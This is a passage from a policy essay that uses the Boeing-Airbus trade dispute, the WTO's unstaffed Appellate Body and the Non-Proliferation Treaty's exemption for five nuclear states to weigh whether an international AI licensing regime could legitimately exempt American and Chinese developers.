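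The truce has lasted, but under strain. The EU continued its suspension from 11 July 2026 and will keep it under review, according to *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, a circular from Gafta, the grain trade's association, whose members export some of the goods on the EU's list. By then the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had announced a record €3 billion ($3.4 billion) loan to Airbus for research and development. In October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that the EU had given him no details of the loan and that it threatened the truce (Lawder and Shepardson, 2026, *USTR Greer tells EU that loan to Airbus threatens trade truce*). He called Airbus a "national champion" (Rogelberg, 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). An EU spokesperson replied that Brussels was "fully committed" to the 2021 deal (Naharnet, 2026, *US official warns EU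 Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*).

Two AI champions could easily end up in the same position. If an international body found that an American and a Chinese developer had each trained a forbidden model, each government could lawfully penalize the other, and might do so for a year or two. Washington could then drop its case in return for Beijing dropping its own, and both developers would keep their models.

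Such a truce would be worse for other countries than the one over aircraft. When governments subsidise airliners, foreign airlines get cheaper planes, and the subsidies do not make the planes more likely to crash. If two governments forgive each other's unsafe AI models, people in other countries bear a risk they did not agree to. A licensing treaty could allow any member to continue a case after the original complainant settled, but a third country would then have to punish both superpowers.

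A dispute over AI between the United States and China may also end less calmly than the aircraft dispute did. The United States and the EU are allies, and competition from China helped bring them together, but the United States and China have no common competitor in AI. They might find a shared interest in avoiding accidents, or they might keep the penalties in place and go on breaking the rules. The aircraft dispute still supports the view that a rival can impose a lawful penalty on a champion's home government, although after 17 years neither government had stopped supporting its champion.

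### What the compliance rates measure

Many trade lawyers regard WTO dispute settlement as unusually successful. In *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (2007), Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal affairs division, reviewed the rulings members had adopted between 1995 and early 2007. About nine in ten found a violation, and in most of those cases the loser had already changed the offending measure. Such counts depend heavily on what the loser reports and whether the winner objects, so they are less reliable for cases like the Chinese payment card dispute.

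Other researchers have studied whether trade increased after rulings. Michael Bechtel and Thomas Sattler (2015), in *What Is Litigation in the World Trade Organization Worth?*, compared trade in the disputed sectors before and after panel rulings. They estimate that complainants' exports to the losing country rose by about $10.5 billion over three years. Countries that had joined another country's case gained about as much as those that had brought it. Stephen Chaudoin, Jeffrey Kucik and Krzysztof Pelc (2016), in *Do WTO Disputes Actually Increase Trade?*, used data on the specific products in dispute and found no general increase in imports. The results may differ because the first study looked at whole sectors, which include a lot of trade that no ruling covers.

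A compliance rate also shows little about who complies with whom. Chad Bown (2004), in *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement*, studied disputes between 1973 and 1998 and found that losing governments opened their markets more when they exported a lot to the complainant and so had more to fear from its tariffs. That fits the difference between the EU and Antigua. Lauren Peritz (2020), in *When Are International Institutions Effective?*, used similar trade flows to estimate what trade would have been without each ruling. She found weaker compliance in countries where more institutions or parties could block a change in the law. The United States is such a country, and Congress took six years to carry out the export tax ruling in full.

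None of these studies can show how governments would behave over frontier AI. As Downs and colleagues argued about treaties in general, governments mostly agree to rules they expect to keep, and a high rate of compliance with rules on steel, beef and car parts may be partly due to the modest stakes.

### An appeals court without judges

Blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body has given the United States a simpler way to avoid rulings than disobeying them. The body needs three judges to hear a case, and WTO members must agree unanimously on new ones. Washington refused to agree, the existing judges' terms ran out, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals. A country that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, and members can't adopt the panel's ruling while the appeal is pending. The United States did this in October 2020, after a panel ruled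 for China over the tariffs of Trump's first term.

American officials under presidents of both parties have objected to the court for years, saying that its judges invented obligations members had never accepted. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, asked for the 102nd time to start choosing judges. The United States refused again and referred to 56 examples of the judges exceeding their authority, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting it blocked Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs. It can do that only once, because when Brazil asks again the members must set up the panel unless they all agree not to. But if Brazil wins, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the court, which has no judges to hear the case.

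China, unlike the United States, belongs to an arrangement under which members, including the EU, send appeals to arbitrators. In July 2025, China lost a case there to the EU over Chinese courts' orders in patent disputes. Discussions about repairing the wider system have gone on since 2022, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

An AI regime could fairly easily prevent any single member from emptying its court, either by keeping judges in office until they are replaced or by letting a majority appoint them. But the United States accepted automatic adoption of WTO rulings when it expected to win most of its cases. After seeing how the WTO's court developed, it would probably insist on more control over the next one.

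### Measures tied to national security

GATT also has a security exception. Article XXI allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in listed circumstances, such as trade in arms or an emergency in international relations. The United States argues that the words "it considers" leave the decision entirely to the country acting. A panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. It held that panels may check whether one of the listed circumstances exists, then ruled for Russia because the conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

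In December 2022 WTO panels applied similar reasoning to the American tariffs on steel and aluminium that Trump had imposed in 2018 on security grounds, and ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The Biden administration said it would not let WTO panels decide questions of national security. It kept the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges to hear the case.

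In July 2026, Trump used the same domestic law to issue a proclamation on imported aircraft, engines and parts after the Commerce Department investigated their effect on national security (Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Commercial Aircraft, Jet Engines, and Aircraft and Engine Parts* (2026)). If a passenger jet can raise a security question, a frontier AI model certainly can, and the grounds for concern are stronger.

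An AI treaty would therefore need to say who decides whether the exception applies. Either superpower could quickly exempt its own champion if each government decided for itself, but the United States and China might refuse to sign if judges decided. One compromise would let a government claim the exception but require it to give up something in return, perhaps its right to object when the other side trained a comparable model. That would keep the superpowers even with each other but would not improve safety.

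### Penalties that arrive after the breach

WTO penalties start only after the deadline for compliance has passed, and they do not cover earlier losses. The United States faced no penalty for George W. Bush's steel tariffs, which lasted 21 months. A government that wants illegal protection for only a year or two can usually avoid WTO penalties.

Let *v* be what a government gains each year from breaking a rule, *N* the number of years the breach lasts, *T* the years before the penalty begins and *w* its yearly cost to the government. If the breach lasts longer than *T*, the penalty outweighs the gain only if

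*w* × (*N* − *T*) > *v* × *N*.

To deter a breach that lasts ten years, with a penalty that begins after five, *w* must be more than twice *v*. But arbitrators usually tie the penalty to the harm the complainant suffers, which may be smaller than *v*. If the breach ends before the penalty begins, no value of *w* will deter it. A six-month training run would be over before a WTO case got much beyond the opening talks, and the developer would still have the model.

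A WTO panel once tried to undo a completed violation. Australia had given Howe, a leather company, a grant of A$30 million that broke the rules on export subsidies. In January 2000 the panel said Howe should repay all of it, although the United States, which had brought the case, had not asked for that much. Several governments objected that the WTO should not impose retroactive remedies. Australia and the United States settled for a partial repayment, and later panels have not tried this again. Howe could return the money, but an AI developer that deleted its model would still keep what its engineers had learned from training it.

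## How the nuclear order exempts five states and what that has cost it

WTO rules are the same on paper for the United States and Antigua, although only the United States can effectively punish the other for a breach. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is unequal even on paper, because it allows five members to keep nuclear weapons and forbids all the others to acquire them. Almost every country has joined anyway, so the treaty is probably the best test of whether weaker states will follow rules that exempt the strongest.

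The five are legally exempt from the ban on nuclear weapons and from compulsory inspections. In practice, they are also exempt from the duty they accepted to negotiate disarmament, because nobody can make them do it.

### What the treaty's text allows

Article IX of the treaty, reproduced in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so, China only about two years before the cutoff. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons, as South Africa did in 1991 after dismantling six bombs. The definition doesn't depend on how responsibly a country behaves. China was going through the Cultural Revolution when the treaty opened for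 signature in 1968, and it didn't join until 1992, but it still qualified.

Article III requires International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. Liou's *Legally bound* explains that these countries must declare all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, while the five have only "voluntary offer" agreements. Each of the five lists some facilities, and the agency may choose which of them to inspect.

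The five made these offers mainly to address other countries' commercial concerns. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose trade secrets while American and British firms escaped them. The offers were a response to such worries, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page from the British nuclear regulator, ONR.

The burden of inspection is still far from equal. A list from Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, shows ten facilities in the five countries that were under inspection or held inspected material in 2022. Only one was in the United States, which had more than 90 power reactors. The IAEA has little money for such inspections, and little reason to check whether a country with thousands of warheads is secretly making material for more. The five may also withdraw material from inspection, and the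 IAEA limits its annual conclusion about them to "selected facilities".

The other members cannot end the exemption on their own. Under Article VIII of the treaty, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. France alone, for example, could block a change that all 186 countries without nuclear weapons wanted.

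### A duty without a deadline

In return, the five are bound by Article VI, which commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no date for disarmament and no penalty for failing to negotiate, and the treaty assigns nobody to judge whether a country has tried. The drafters did set deadlines for states without nuclear weapons. Article III gave the first of these states to join 180 days to start negotiating their inspection agreements, and 18 months after that to bring them into force.

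The nearest thing to supervision of the five states is a conference every five years at which the parties review the treaty. The conference decides by consensus, so each of the five can block any criticism of itself.

As a group, the five have partly disarmed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and roughly 12,000 in 2025. Washington and Moscow made nearly all the cuts, mostly as the Cold War ended and for reasons of their own, so it is hard to know how much Article VI contributed.

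The practical exemption has also covered trade in nuclear equipment. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, a centrifuge part, to a Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for weapons. China had by then joined the NPT, which forbids members to supply specialised enrichment equipment to countries such as Pakistan unless the resulting material is under inspection. The sale arguably broke that rule, and American law provided for sanctions. In May 1996 the Clinton administration decided against them, saying it had no evidence that China's leaders had known of the sale. American companies also had large contracts in China at stake. China promised not to help uninspected facilities again, which was useful, but Pakistan kept the magnets it had already bought.

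### Six findings, none against the five

The IAEA is better at establishing violations than a body under the MIRI draft would be. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009), written by a former head of the agency's inspections, sets out the procedure. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 countries. The board may then formally find the country non-compliant, tell it to correct the breach and report the country to the UN Security Council. The board decides by vote, and no member has a veto.

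The agency also doesn't have to prove that a country has diverted material to a bomb. Carlson (2022) points out in *IAEA safeguards* that the board can act when the agency cannot verify that no diversion occurred. A government that shuts out inspectors therefore makes a finding against it more likely. A licensing regime would need the same rule, or a superpower could protect its champion by refusing access to the evidence.

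Carlson counts six states that the board had reported for non-compliance by 2022.

| State | Year of finding | Main breach | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret weapons programme | Condemned it; sanctions over Kuwait were already in force |
| Romania | 1992 | Secret plutonium experiment under the old dictatorship | No penalty |
| North Korea | 1993 | Refused inspectors access to suspected waste sites | Urged it to comply; sanctions followed its first test in 2006 |
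| Libya | 2004 | Secret weapons programme, which it had just abandoned | Welcomed its cooperation |
| Iran | 2005 | Years of undeclared nuclear work | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | Undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | No penalty |

(Carlson dates the Iranian case to 2006, when the board reported it to the Council, but Goldschmidt puts the formal finding in September 2005.)

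None of the six is a nuclear-weapon state, but this is weak evidence of how well the five behave, because their legal exemption alone would produce a list like this one. They have no comprehensive inspection agreements to break, and a country that may lawfully make bomb material can't be guilty of diverting it.

The table omits South Korea and Egypt, whose cases are more informative. In 2004 the director general reported that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments, and in 2005 that Egypt had repeatedly failed to report nuclear material and facilities. Goldschmidt considers both cases non-compliance, but the board made no formal finding against either country. He thinks its decision on South Korea was at least partly political. The board also had respectable reasons for leniency, since South Korea had come forward by itself and the experiments were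 small. But Romania's new government had also come forward, over a tiny amount of plutonium, and the board still reported Romania. South Korea and Egypt were both close partners of the United States, so the five states' protection may extend in part to their partners.

### Iran and the veto

A finding carries no penalty by itself. The board can end a country's technical assistance from the agency, but only the Security Council can impose a serious penalty. The Council's five veto-holding members are the same countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, so it can't penalise any of them over Article VI. The overlap began as a coincidence, since the UN Charter gave them their seats in 1945, before most of them had the bomb.

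The system worked tolerably well against Iran while the five agreed. In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, then sanctioned it repeatedly when it refused. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in a deal with the five and Germany, and the Council lifted most of the sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

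The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal had prepared for a veto. Any remaining participant could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia or China could therefore veto new sanctions but not the return of the old ones. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China, two of the governments whose enforcement mattered most, called the step invalid and refused to carry out the sanctions. An automatic penalty can avoid a veto, but it still depends on governments to enforce it.

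On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025) quotes the resolution, which cites "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to TVC News, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June. Inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and the United States also attacked on 22 June, according to an IAEA report to its board (2025).

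Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed ones. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates a further finding over this refusal to June 2026. By then, a second war, which began on 28 February, had damaged more nuclear facilities. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20* (2026).

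Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the restored sanctions. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the Council's role in the matter had expired in October 2025. In March 2024, Russia had used its veto to end a similar panel on North Korea. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, cannot overturn a veto. It debated the Iran veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

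The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked the Council in October for immediate access, calling it Iran's legal obligation (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 13 November his agency reported that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year and has never let inspectors see (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", and Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). As of 5 December, the Council does not appear to have penalised Iran over the September referral.

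Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and its president has offered to accept inspections as part of a wider agreement, so Iran's position is not simply defiance. Other members have also seen two nuclear-armed states, one of which never joined the treaty, bomb a member's inspected facilities. The attacks did more damage to Iran's enrichment plants than sanctions had, but they also left the agency unable to check what remains.

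Iran therefore complicates the sceptics' claim that international rules bind only the weak. It has suffered more for its breaches than any superpower is likely to, but the heaviest penalties were air strikes by other countries. The Council's own enforcement has stalled because two members with vetoes protect Iran.

### Taking the five to court

Other states have tried to get judges to enforce Article VI. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The Court replied in July 1996 that it would generally be unlawful, but that the Court could not decide about an extreme case in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that answer, and the president's casting vote settled it. They held unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them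 to a conclusion. The bench included a judge from each of the five nuclear-weapon states.

The opinion was advisory, so it was not binding, and it went further than the treaty's wording. Christopher Ford, then an American arms control official, objected in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that Article VI requires countries to pursue negotiations, and that no country can promise to conclude them when success depends on others. That is a fair reading, but it would let a government negotiate indefinitely as long as it seemed sincere.

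The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding judgment. In April 2014 this country of well under 100,000 people sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six, including the United States and China, would have had to consent, and none did.

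In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether anyone had broken the duty to negotiate. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the Marshall Islands had not first made clear to each government that it was accusing that government of a breach. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president again had the casting vote. All six judges from nuclear-armed countries voted to dismiss it. They may have had good legal reasons, but the test was stricter than the one the Court had usually applied, as the dissenters pointed out.

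The Marshall Islands might have fixed the defect in its case by sending a letter and suing again. Britain prevented this in February 2017 by changing the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. It now excludes disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agree to take part. A separate lawsuit in the United States failed that July, when a federal appeals court held that American judges could not enforce Article VI.

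Many governments had by then given up on persuading the five and written a treaty without them. In July 2017, countries voted 122 to 1, with one abstention, to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to make, possess, use or threaten to use them. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. The five boycotted the negotiations, and in 2018 they jointly declared that the treaty would not bind them.

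The ban has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for landmines. It could take decades to find out whether this works, and governments that answer to voters will probably feel the shame sooner than others. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa led the campaign for the ban in protest against the NPT's exemption, but all four remain committed members of that treaty.

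### India's refusal and its reward

India took its objection further by never joining the treaty. It was one of 21 countries that abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text in 1968, according to a vote list that the IAEA published with the treaty. France, which the treaty exempted, also abstained. Indian governments said that the treaty barred unarmed states from getting nuclear weapons but let armed states keep theirs. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, put the complaint in the title of an article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

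The Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair, but that may not explain why India built the bomb. India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear device two years later. Even a treaty that treated all states equally would have had to disarm China to remove India's main reason for wanting nuclear weapons. Pakistan then stayed out of the treaty largely because India did. Both countries plausibly stayed out because of China's exemption, and hardly because of a general complaint about equality.

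India's absence from the treaty also led to a new exemption. Its 1974 test had used plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. India did not qualify, but the United States wanted it as a partner against China and in September 2008 persuaded the 45-member group to waive the rule for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted but gave way under heavy lobbying.

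India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test. In return, a waiver let it buy nuclear fuel and technology abroad while keeping its other reactors and its weapons outside inspection. Supporters could argue that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before. For countries such as Brazil and South Africa, which had given up their weapons work to join the treaty, the waiver meant that a state could refuse to join, build a bomb and eventually get much of the trade that members enjoy. China soon agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, which had no waiver, and said an older contract covered them.

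### Three failed conferences

The members of the NPT failed to agree on a final document at their eleventh review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026. They had also failed in 2015 and 2022, so this is the first time three conferences in a row have failed. Only the conferences of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced an agreed review.

The immediate cause of the latest failure was a dispute over Iran, not the exemption. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Washington insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused it. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each broke down over a single regional issue. The issue in 2015 was a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction in the Middle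 East, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

An agreement might not have been worth much, though. Wilfred Wan, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks that blaming the Iran dispute hides how weak the draft already was (Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*). Flatoff and Kimball found that the five had worked together to strip out specific disarmament commitments, even though the United States was accusing China of a secret nuclear test and the British and French were helping Ukraine fight Russia.

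The first draft said that the treaty's indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), a record of the closing meeting, lists that sentence among the deletions. References to the urgency of disarmament and criticism of growing arsenals were also removed. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the five states also had the conference remove a call for them to begin negotiations, which is hard to reconcile with their existing treaty obligation to pursue them.

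The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the five that it was "simply wrong" to assume that others would keep meeting their treaty obligations if the five did not meet theirs. *A Broken Bargain*, by the British think tank BASIC, similarly argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's duties as separate, although its members accepted them as a package.

The five also had less progress on disarmament to show in 2026 than at earlier conferences. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Chatham House notes that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, while China's is growing quickly. Russia had proposed that both sides observe the old limits for another year. The exemption did not cause New START's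 end, which had more to do with Ukraine and American worries about China. But cuts agreed by Washington and Moscow were the five's best evidence that they took Article VI seriously, and the other members had no way to penalise either government for letting the limits lapse.

### Why so few countries have built the bomb

The exemption does not seem to have ruined the treaty's legitimacy, since members have not left or cheated in large numbers. The treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and is the only member to have done so. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world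 of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty may get too much credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Most countries never wanted a bomb, and many that could have built one had American protection. Downs and colleagues warn that states may comply with a treaty because it requires little change in their behavior. That warning applies especially to this treaty, because a state with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by renouncing them.

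A simple comparison of NPT members and non-members would confuse the treaty's effect with countries' reasons for joining. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by using each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, then comparing countries with similar inclinations. Members were still substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The method can't remove every hidden difference, since a government might like treaties in general and still want a bomb, or the reverse, but the result makes it hard to argue that the treaty only formalized decisions countries had already made.

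The result concerns what members did, not whether they thought the treaty was fair. A government may resent the exemption but stay in the treaty because its neighbours have also renounced nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil, for example, both ran secret nuclear programmes under military rule, and each gained more from the other's restraint than it would have from French disarmament.

Jeffrey Knopf addressed fairness more directly in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), which examined diplomats' frequent claim that disarmament by the five would make other states more willing to keep and enforce the rules. He distinguished the ways this might happen, such as through a sense of obligation or a stronger norm against the bomb, and compared them with the evidence on how governments make these decisions. He also considered whether disarmament could have the opposite effect, because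 an ally that relies on American nuclear weapons might want its own if Washington gave them up. He concluded that disarmament probably helps, but modestly and more in some countries than in others, and that security threats and alliances usually matter more.

Resentment of the exemption seems to have done more harm to attempts to strengthen the treaty than to compliance with the original rules. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up an optional additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice. Of the 181 countries with comprehensive inspections, 135 had the protocol in force in 2022, according to Liou. Many of the others have little or no nuclear industry, but Brazil enriches uranium and is building a nuclear-powered submarine. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil declared that it would accept no further restrictions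 until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt has refused the protocol while Israel stays outside the treaty. Both governments may have other motives for limiting inspections, but the exemption gives them a reason they can defend publicly.

### An arrangement between superpowers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman doubt that fairness contributed much to the treaty's success. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they argue from a mathematical model and Cold War history that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. Each superpower wanted to stop the other's allies from getting the bomb and could most easily restrain its own. The Soviet Union cared most about West Germany, and the United States was willing to restrain West Germany if the Soviet Union did the same with its own partners. Together they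 could reward countries that joined and penalize many that refused.

This explains several things that the idea of a fair bargain does not. The five have mostly refrained from criticizing one another over Article VI. Enforcement has been hard on countries without protectors and lenient where strictness would have hurt the enforcers' other interests, as with Israel and later India. The theory also fits Miller's finding that the threat of American sanctions deterred countries dependent on Washington. It explains less well why Sweden and Switzerland, which depended on neither superpower in the same way, gave up their nuclear weapons research, or why so many small states worked so hard at the review conferences, so collusion and consent probably both mattered.

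If Coe and Vaynman are right, rivalry among powerful states threatens the treaty more than resentment among weak ones. Events in 2026 give this some support. In May the five cooperated to protect their exemption, but in September they could not agree even to monitor sanctions against Iran. Enforcement against other countries, the part of the arrangement that served everyone, has broken down.

### Whether the exemption was meant to last

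Defenders of the exemption say that the choice in 1968 was between unequal rules and no rules. None of the five would have given up its weapons, and two of them did not even sign the treaty. Without rules, the neighbours of India and West Germany would have had more to fear. Joseph Nye argued on moral grounds in *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (1985) that states can reasonably accept an unequal arrangement if the likely alternative is a greater risk of nuclear war, and most governments have acted as though they agreed.

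The treaty does not provide for the five states' exemption to expire, so the usual reply, that the other members agreed to something temporary, overstates the legal position. It better describes what those members expected and the leverage they had. Article VI pointed towards disarmament, and Article X gave the treaty an initial life of 25 years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The five badly wanted the treaty to continue and, unusually, needed the other members' votes.

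In May 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. They could have renewed it for, say, five years at a time and made each renewal depend on progress toward disarmament. Along with the extension, they adopted political promises that included finishing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. Negotiators finished the test ban that year, but it is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed without ratifying it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

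The members without nuclear weapons had some reason to accept the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. A treaty that might lapse every few years would have made their neighbours' promises less reliable as well as their own. But the extension meant they could no longer put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states by threatening not to renew the treaty. The only comparable pressure a member can now apply is to leave, on three months' notice, and a country that left would lose its best protection against its neighbours acquiring nuclear weapons.

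## What an exemption for the United States and China would mean for an AI regime's legitimacy

In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage over the five that had them. Countries negotiating an AI regime would start in a stronger position, because they could still refuse to join. They would have to decide whether to exempt American and Chinese developers from penalties that everyone else faced, and what to ask for in return.

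Members might regard a regime as legitimate because its procedure is fair, meaning that affected countries have a say and the body follows its own rules. They might also judge it by its results, such as whether fewer people come to harm. Or they might care most about equal treatment, with the same penalty for the same breach whoever commits it.

A regime can have a fair procedure, equal treatment or good results without having all three. For example, a hundred governments could negotiate openly and still agree on privileges for two of them, while Washington and Beijing could run a regime by themselves and prevent accidents everywhere. Any exemption makes treatment less equal. The procedure may remain fair if the exemption is written into the rules and the other members freely accept it. An exemption that exists only in practice damages the procedure too, because the regime fails to impose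 a penalty its rules require. The effect on results depends on how much of the danger comes from the exempt developers and whether the superpowers would have joined without special terms.

States' consent seems able to offset much of the damage that unequal treatment does to a regime's legitimacy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, rates the legitimacy of the International Atomic Energy Agency as adequate because nearly every country has accepted its authority by treaty. It adds that uneven enforcement weakens the agency's reputation for neutrality.

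### Special rights as the price of joining

Some people would grant the exemption because they think the alternative is a regime without the two countries that matter most. Such bargains have precedents in international law. *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (Simpson, 2004) describes how a legal order based on the equality of states has made room for the great powers since the early nineteenth century. Simpson calls this arrangement "legalised hegemony", a definition he repeats in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2012). Under it, a small elite of states has constitutional privileges, rights and duties, lesser states recognise the elite's superior status as a political fact, and the elite states treat one another as rough equals.

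The UN Charter is the best-known case. When smaller countries attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy. The smaller countries accepted the veto. Simpson notes that even the Dutch jurist Pieter Kooijmans, who wrote a book on the legal equality of states, thought the legal order had to recognise some inequalities to succeed.

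In Simpson's account, the elite has duties, and its position depends on recognition by the lesser states. Two governments that ignored an AI regime would be powerful but would not have this kind of hegemony.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager 2024) outlines a possible comparable bargain over AI, called "NPT+". A small club of major powers would keep the most powerful AI to itself, agree on norms for using it, and compensate everyone else, perhaps by letting them use the models over the internet without receiving copies. Because the plan leaves the great powers wide latitude, it needs no intrusive inspection of the United States or China.

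Their main argument comes from a review of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, in which they found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The superpowers, for example, gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones, and that ban had no verification system. The INF treaty on missiles did have inspections, but it left both sides with other missiles that could reach the same targets. The finding is narrow because it excludes every treaty where a substitute existed, but it is still relevant to frontier AI, which has no obvious substitute.

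Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could easily divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and they see no way to avoid a stratified international system if only some countries hold the technology. They do not recommend the plan outright. They think a club would be enough only if the temptation to take risks levels off as AI improves. It levelled off with nuclear weapons because another warhead added little once a country could retaliate after any attack. If each more powerful model still seems worth the risk of building it, the club's members will keep racing, and the regime will have exempted the main source of danger.

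The members of the elite also have to regard each other's terms as fair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a work by Boudreaux and colleagues that discusses the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. In their account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

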